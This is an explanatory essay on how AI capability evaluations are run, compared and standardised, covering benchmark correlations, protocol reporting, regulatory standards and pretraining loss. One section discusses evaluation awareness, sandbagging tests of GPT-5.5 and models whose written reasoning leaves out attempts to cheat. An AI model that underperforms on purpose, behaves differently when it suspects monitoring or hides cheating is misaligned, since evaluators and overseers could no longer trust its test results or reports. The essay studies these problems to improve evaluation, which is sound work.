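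The right check depends on the decision it will inform. A company buying a few licences can't justify a $126,000 trial, but it can have its own reviewers judge 50 patches from each candidate model. A government deciding whether models could help inexperienced people cause serious harm has good reason to pay for a trial, because it needs to know what people can do with a model rather than what the model does alone.

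### When a model recognises the test

A realistic task can still give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. This matters most for tests of honesty and obedience to rules, where a model may behave well because the situation appears to be monitored. It could also affect ability scores, by leading the model to take more care or to underperform deliberately.

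Apollo Research's sandbagging tests of GPT-5.5 show how hard such results are to interpret. The model's reasoning showed suspicion in 52% of the samples with apparent penalties for high scores and in none of the control samples, so the suspicion wasn't just habitual.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could often recognise that kind of test. But the scenarios contained unusual hints about the consequences of a high score, so the 52% can't be applied to an ordinary coding benchmark. The result also doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, because the experiment didn't compare the same scenarios with and without suspicion. If a model's written reasoning shows no suspicion, that is only weak evidence that the model had none. UK AISI found that models' written reasoning often left out their attempts to cheat, and it could also leave out suspicion. Newer models may be better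 or worse at spotting tests, so evaluators need to measure each one separately.

To check whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test, an evaluator can give it two versions of each task that differ only in those cues. One version might use the file name "eval_task_12" and a made-up company, while the other copies the layout of a real project. If the evaluator assigns the versions to trials at random, a difference in behaviour shows that the cues matter. The absence of a difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

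Splitting the results by suspicion also shows how much evidence a clean record provides. Suppose a model breaks no rules in 200 trials. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of rule-breaking is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, or 1.5%. If the model showed suspicion in 104 trials, only 96 remain, and the limit rises to 3.1%. Even that may be too low if the model hid its suspicion in some of those 96 trials, or if they contained fewer temptations.

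The best check is to compare test results with records of real use. If a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of test trials and in 1% of comparable real sessions, the test understated the violation rate, whatever the cause. The evaluator needs users' permission and a good way to detect violations, and the check comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### The defence of artificial tests

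An evaluator can repeat artificial tests exactly, run them on a new model within hours, and publish enough detail for others to check the result. At $2 per attempt, running 100 tasks once costs $200, a tiny fraction of the price of the trial described above. METR doesn't argue against using benchmarks to compare models, even though its merge review shows that benchmark scores can greatly overstate real performance.

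Test scores can be too high or too low as estimates of real performance and still rank models correctly. If every model's merge rate were exactly half its test score, the test would be a perfect guide to which model to choose, but a bad guide to whether any of them was good enough to use without supervision.

Scores from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) allow a rough check of the claim about order. Seven models took FrontierCode 1.1, which includes maintainers' criteria, and three other coding tests. The table gives each model's place:

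| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| SWE-1.7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)],

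where d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. FrontierCode's correlation is 0.82 with each version of Terminal-Bench and 0.54 with DeepSWE.

That looks encouraging for Terminal-Bench, but SWE-1.7 came last on every test, which makes the agreement look stronger. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.71 and 0.26. These lower figures are more relevant to a buyer, who has usually ruled out the weakest model and is choosing between close rivals. With only seven models, a correlation of 0.82 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 0.2 to nearly 1. And because FrontierCode is itself a test, a high correlation would show only that the other tests agree with a more careful one.

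Better evidence would come from comparing test scores with an outcome from real work, such as the share of patches that maintainers merge or the time that users save, across many more systems. With 30 systems, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.8 would run from about 0.62 to 0.90. Different versions of one model shouldn't count as independent systems, since they share strengths and weaknesses.

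The systems should also come from about the same date. Almost every measure of AI ability rises over several years, so two tests can correlate strongly over that period even if neither helps anyone choose between current models. The researchers should then fix their prediction in advance and test it on models released later. This is especially important because the relationship can change as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

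If a cheap test passed these checks, an evaluator could run it on every new model and reserve the expensive tests for the two or three leading candidates. The evaluator could occasionally include a low-scoring model in the expensive tests to check whether the cheap test was giving low scores to models that people would find useful.

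## Reporting the protocol, and the case for and against standard ones

Nobody can check a cheap test against years of real outcomes if developers keep changing how they run it. The leading developers reported scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified for long enough to show how often such changes happen:

| Model | Setup the developer used for SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks; command line, file editor and planning tool |
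| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks; no planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same setup, averaged over 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on; 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort; 5 trials |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 tasks; 4 trials, where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks; command line, file tool and submit tool; 10 trials |

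From o3-mini on, OpenAI and Anthropic never used the same set of tasks. A model that solved 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks could have scored from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. That range is wider than many gaps between leading models.

The number of trials matters much less, since it affects only the score's precision. If results vary between runs as much as in the earlier sample-size example (W = 0.08), the standard error from run-to-run variation on 500 tasks is about 0.6 points with five trials and 0.25 points with 25 trials. Turning on reasoning, however, can raise the score itself. Opus 4.6 might have beaten Opus 4.5 because it was a better model or because Anthropic let it reason, and we can't separate these causes using only the two published scores.

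Some changes probably have ordinary explanations. Suppose a company plans ten trials, a fault spoils three, and nobody wants to delay the launch. The company could report the remaining seven or only five of them. Picking the best five of the seven would add only about half a point here, but a reader can't tell whether the company did that.

Other benchmarks have similar histories. On AIME, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the vote and given the model tools. OpenAI warned in a footnote against directly comparing scores with and without tools, but anyone who copies the score into another table can easily omit the footnote.

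### What published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards*, the reporting format from June 2026, includes a tool that looks for such gaps across the public record. The paper combines results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers. They cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives a slightly higher count) from 30 organisations.

The tool first works out what each score refers to. For example, it traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH to Artificial Analysis's figure for accuracy on the advanced-maths part of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family. It then checks whether the record gives enough detail to rerun the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources agree.

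| Check | What the tool found |
|---|---|
| Can someone rerun the test? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting |
| Which settings were missing? | The output limit in 95.6% of results and the temperature, which controls randomness, in 93.9% |
| What about agents? | No result gave the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent |
| How complete is the documentation? | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information the format asks for |
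| Who reported the score? | Only one party in 98.2% of cases |
| Do organisations agree? | In 94 of 181 groups with several reporters, scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold |

Both the developer and a third party had reported a score for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records contained none.

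These figures partly reflect the database's limits. The tool reads fixed fields, so it may count a setting as missing when a developer gave it only in a footnote to a long document. The documentation figure is especially weak because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description for the tool to read, so it probably found none for the median benchmark. Even so, a reader who consults the same leaderboards will find much the same gaps.

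The tool also doesn't account for chance, so different setups don't explain all 94 disagreements. With the same variation between runs as before, two identical tests of one model on 100 tasks would differ by more than 5 points about 21% of the time. That could explain some of the disagreements, but probably not most of them.

The list of basic settings also leaves out reasoning effort, even though it requires the temperature, which some reasoning models don't let users change. A record could therefore pass the check without showing whether the model ran at low or maximum effort.

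### A protocol statement to fill in

The statement below covers the choices that most often change a score. The entries describe an invented test of a model called M.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often M fixes a reported bug in one attempt, without help |
| Protocol version | 3.0.0; versions 2.x had a smaller token budget, so their scores aren't comparable |
| Tasks | 400 of 412; the other 12 no longer install, and we dropped them before the run |
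| Model and provider | M, version of 3 November 2026, on its developer's own service; safeguards on |
| Harness | Standard harness 1.8; command line and Python; no internet; summarises the record at 130,000 tokens |
| Prompt | Same published text for every model; tuning used 60 other tasks |
| Reasoning | Requested and ran at "high"; average of 21,000 reasoning tokens per trial; default temperature |
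| Limits | 5 million tokens per trial, including input, and 4 hours; 6% of trials ran out of tokens and 1% out of time, and all count as failures |
| Trials | 3 per task, averaged; one submission per trial |
| Grader | The project's tests, which agreed with two engineers on 93 of 100 sampled patches |
| Invalid runs | Reran 9 provider failures; counted 4 cases of cheating as failures; no refusals |
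| Result | 58.0% (95% confidence interval 53.8% to 62.2% for similar tasks in general) |
| Smaller budgets | 41% at 200,000 tokens; 53% at 1 million |
| Cost | $1,044 at prices on 1 December 2026, or $1.50 per successful trial |
| Independence | A university ran and paid for the test; the developer saw the results a week early and could not change them |
| Plan and logs | Registered before the run; no departures; logs available on request |

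An evaluator who can't fill in a line should say so, because an empty "invalid runs" line could mean that no runs were invalid or that nobody checked.

The version number follows a scheme that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests for evaluation code. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. The Network also wants evaluators to label each log as coming from debugging, development or the final test. Without those labels, someone checking the logs later could mistake a practice run for the reported one.

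Few people will read all 16 lines, so the score needs a short label that people can quote with it, such as "58%, standard harness, high effort, 5 million tokens, one attempt". A headline writer may still drop the label, but copying it is easier than looking up a footnote.

### Common reporting, common procedures and common testers

"Standardisation" can mean three different things. With common reporting, developers test their models however they like but publish the same kinds of details about their methods. With a common procedure, they all use the same tasks, harness, limits and grader. With a common body, an outside organisation runs the tests and produces the scores instead of the developers.

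Other industries have combined these in different ways. American public companies prepare their own accounts under shared rules, outside auditors check them, and since 2002 a public board has overseen the auditors. MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, has a common procedure, but companies run it on their own machines and submit the results for review. Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997, sets its own procedure and publishes its own ratings.

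AI models are harder to test this way than cars. A buyer can be fairly sure that a new car matches the one Euro NCAP crash-tested. An AI developer can send an outside tester one version of a model and release a slightly different one, or change how it serves the model a month later. Checking that the tested and released versions match is an unsolved practical problem, and a common body would have to deal with it before people could rely on its scores to judge the released product.

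### What each kind of standard would achieve

Common reporting takes the least effort of the three, and it lets readers reject bad comparisons. Someone who knows that Anthropic turned on reasoning for Opus 4.6 won't treat the whole gain over Opus 4.5 as progress. But somebody still has to run Opus 4.6 without reasoning to find out how it would have done.

A common procedure limits selective reporting. Suppose a developer can defend four different setups, and its model's scores across them have a standard deviation of 3 points. If it reports only the best score, it gains about 3 points on average over a developer that picks one setup in advance. With eight setups, the gain is about 4 points. Common reporting rules would reveal this only if they also required developers to list the setups they tried and dropped.

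Small evaluators would save the most. In the earlier sample-size example, testing one model on 750 tasks at $2 each cost $1,500. A university that wants to compare a new model with ten existing ones would pay $16,500 to test them all. If others had already published scores from exactly the same procedure, it could test only the new model. It would be wise to rerun one old model too, in case a provider or a software update has changed something, and the total would then be $3,000.

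The case for a common testing body is that developers choose which scores to publish at launch, when they most want good news. An outside tester that has promised to publish its results on launch day can't quietly leave out a bad one. It could also run one developer's private test on rivals' models without showing the rivals the questions, which no developer can easily arrange alone. To stay independent, the body would need several funders, and no developer should sit on its board.

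A tester's independence also depends on what it is allowed to disclose. For its assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact anything non-public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know where it is missing. A developer that reports its own results has no obligation to tell readers what it left out.

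### Objections to standards, and the replies

#### A fixed procedure gets old

A token budget that was generous in 2025 may stop a 2026 model partway through a task, and SWE-bench Verified went from a leading test to one that OpenAI advised against using. If a standard takes three years to revise, evaluators could spend two of those years running a test they know is bad.

The usual reply is to revise the procedure and number the versions. Euro NCAP has updated its tests repeatedly and says that ratings from different periods can't be compared. Evaluators can do a little better by running some models under both versions. Suppose an old model has a published score of 60% under version 1 and scores 71% under version 2, while a new model scores 80% under version 2. The new model's score is 20 points higher than the old model's published score, but 11 of those points come from the new procedure.

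The remaining 9 points are the new model's lead under version 2 only. Its lead might be 15 points under version 1, if that version's limits lowered the old model's score more. Running both models under both versions would measure the lead under each, and it costs little more while version 1 still works. So the objection is a good argument against a standard with no budget for revisions, but not against standards in general.

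#### Developers will train for the test

Once buyers and officials rely on one harness, developers will train their models to do well in it. Scores will rise, but some of the gain may not carry over to other software.

Car manufacturers first complained that Euro NCAP's crash tests were so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but five months later a Volvo did. Designing a car to survive a crash test is mostly good for its passengers, because the test resembles a real crash. Similarly, training a model for a benchmark is harmless to the extent that the benchmark resembles real use, so the danger is greatest when the test procedure is artificial.

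Hidden tasks protect against memorised answers, but they don't stop a developer from training on similar tasks in the same harness. They also make the test harder to audit, since outsiders can't look for faulty questions like those OpenAI found in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. One compromise is to publish each set of tasks once it is no longer in use, though this delays outside checks by a year. Sending a task to a developer's own service reveals it to the developer, so the tester also needs an agreement about what the developer may keep.

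#### Some models will look worse than they are

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's own features, which is enough to show that this objection is serious.

MLPerf has long handled a similar problem with two divisions. In the closed division, companies must run an equivalent of the same reference model, so differences in speed come from their hardware and software. In the open division, they may change the model as long as it does the same job. AI evaluators could also publish two runs: a standard run with a fixed harness and budget, and an open run where the developer chooses the harness and reports what it cost. ARC Prize's two harnesses already work much like this, and standard harness sensitivity measures the gap between such runs as a single number.

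Reporting both scores helps only if people compare standard scores with other standard scores. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra shows how tempting it is to use the larger one. The standard could require both scores to appear together, but nobody can enforce that on social media.

A small evaluator that can't afford two full runs could do the open run on part of the benchmark. In the sample-size example, 190 tasks were enough to detect a 10-point difference, so an evaluator that has already done a full standard run could check for a gap of that size for about $380 more.

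#### Someone has to choose what counts

A standard procedure draws attention and money to whatever it measures. If the standard tests are mostly in English and mostly about code, developers have less reason to improve anything else. The collection behind *Evaluation Cards* already contains too many English-language benchmarks and too many of the largest models, because its sources do. Standards committees also tend to attract organisations that can spare the staff, usually large companies and wealthy governments.

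None of the replies fully answers this objection. Publishing the comments on a draft would at least show who asked for what. If people in each field wrote their own standard, more people would have a say in the choices, but results would be harder to compare across fields. Common reporting standards largely avoid the problem because each evaluator still decides what to test. That is a strong reason to start with reporting and add common procedures only for questions that many people need answered in the same way, such as which of several models is best at programming.

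Common reporting carries a risk in dangerous fields, because a full description of how an evaluator got a model to help with a cyberattack would also be useful to attackers. In such cases the evaluator can publish the limits, number of trials and scoring rule, and show the prompts only to a government institute or an auditor.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Only the European Union's rules are backed by law, and none of the public standards specifies which effort level or token budget developers should use.

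| Standard | Legal force | Effort and budgets |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | Covers an agent's budget of tokens, time and money, and its stopping conditions |
| The Network's guidance | Voluntary | Asks evaluators to report effort; leaves agents to other documents |
| NIST's AITE programme | A series of tests, not a rule | Sets no rule for tests that others run |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary | Undisclosed when the White House finished it |
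| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but linked to duties in the AI Act | Sets no level, but tells signatories to minimise under-elicitation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Minimum standards for internal controls still to come |

#### NIST AI 800-2

NIST took comments on its January draft until March 31, 2026. There was no sign of a final version by early December, and the Network's July guidance still linked to the January text. NIST has kept working on related documents, including its report on statistical methods and the November draft on uplift studies.

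NIST asked, among other things, which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging. It said it didn't plan to publish the answers, so the public can read only the comments that their writers released. These tended to ask NIST to do more. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a group of civil rights and civil society organisations, praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and expressed hope that the work would expand. The Box Commons pointed out that licensing bodies, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results. It asked NIST to address tests used for certification, to treat safe behaviour as a separate subject, and to consider readers without technical training. Another comment asked NIST to list reliability as an objective alongside capability.

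These requests are reasonable, but they conflict. An insurer wants a single dependable number, while an evaluator who follows the draft will produce a score with a page of conditions. A longer document would also be harder for a small evaluator to follow, and NIST offers the draft partly to help organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

#### The Network's guidance

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guidance on July 23, after the Network met in Seoul. The guidance is the Network's first such document and is intended mainly for third-party evaluators.

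The guidance goes further on effort than the list of basic settings in *Evaluation Cards*. It recommends reporting the effort setting with the results and choosing one that fits the purpose of the test. It covers token budgets in much less detail, treating them as mostly a matter for agents and referring readers to other sources. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it exactly and still publish a ranking that reverses at ten times the budget.

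#### AITE

NIST has also launched a testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which grades models in selected areas on data that only the programme has (Kelley, July 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will start with models that handle both images and text, and developers can't see the test data in advance.

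This is the closest the United States has to a common public tester. Because its data is hidden, its scores should be harder to inflate than those on public benchmarks. But a test of image understanding won't settle how to compare coding agents, where differences in harness and budget have distorted comparisons the most.

#### The EU's requirements

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name any. Developers can show that they comply by using the Code of Practice or by other means.

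The Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result doesn't come from a fault in the test), external validity and reproducibility. The list doesn't include comparability, so a developer could meet all three requirements with a protocol that no other company uses, and officials would then struggle to say which of two models was more dangerous.

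#### The White House framework and accord

On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not released the document or the measures, or said when companies would start using them. Outsiders can't tell what passing a test would show when the whole procedure is hidden, though there may be security reasons for hiding some of the questions.

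The September 2026 accord is about how companies govern themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

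Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards the auditors are supposed to check.

Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly so that careful audit firms don't lose business to careless ones. An auditor has an interest in such rules, but the worry is sound. Repeating a set of hacking tests like the AI Security Institute's could cost about $3,500 per model, before staff time, while reading the company's own summary costs almost nothing. If both count as an audit, the company has little reason to pay for the tests.

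Even a strict audit of controls might not help anyone compare models. Two companies could both pass by following their own testing procedures every time, but if those procedures were completely different, the audits would not make their scores any more comparable.

### Pretraining loss as a common measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a measure that needs no harness at all. Before a model learns to act as an assistant, its developer trains it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

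L = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(token | the text before it),

where T is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity, another way of writing the same result, is e raised to the power L.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

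OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he welcomes work on shared measures. But he warns that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would have to make up for.

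Loss avoids many of the problems that make benchmark scores hard to compare, because measuring it involves no tools, grader or reasoning effort. It still needs a protocol, which must first specify the text it is measured on. OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own private codebase, so a competitor can't simply repeat the test.

The unit in which loss is reported also matters. Suppose models A and B predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. A's tokeniser splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and B's into 1,250, so A has a loss of 2.0 per token and B has 1.6. B looks better, although the models did equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this if every developer did it.

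Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would be useful but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They worry that developers could game it. They note that a very capable model could surely do without the letter "Z", but would then predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within the limit. They also list difficulties that Pachocki himself had raised, including progress after pretraining and comparisons between companies.

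Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish other figures: how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. This would be a form of common reporting about companies rather than models.

Progress after pretraining is the most important difficulty for evaluation protocols. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, doesn't change the measured pretraining loss, and neither does anything a user does afterwards. A base model has the same loss whether someone later spends $2 or $1,000 on a task with the finished system, so a government can't use a limit on loss to determine what an attacker with $1,000 could do.
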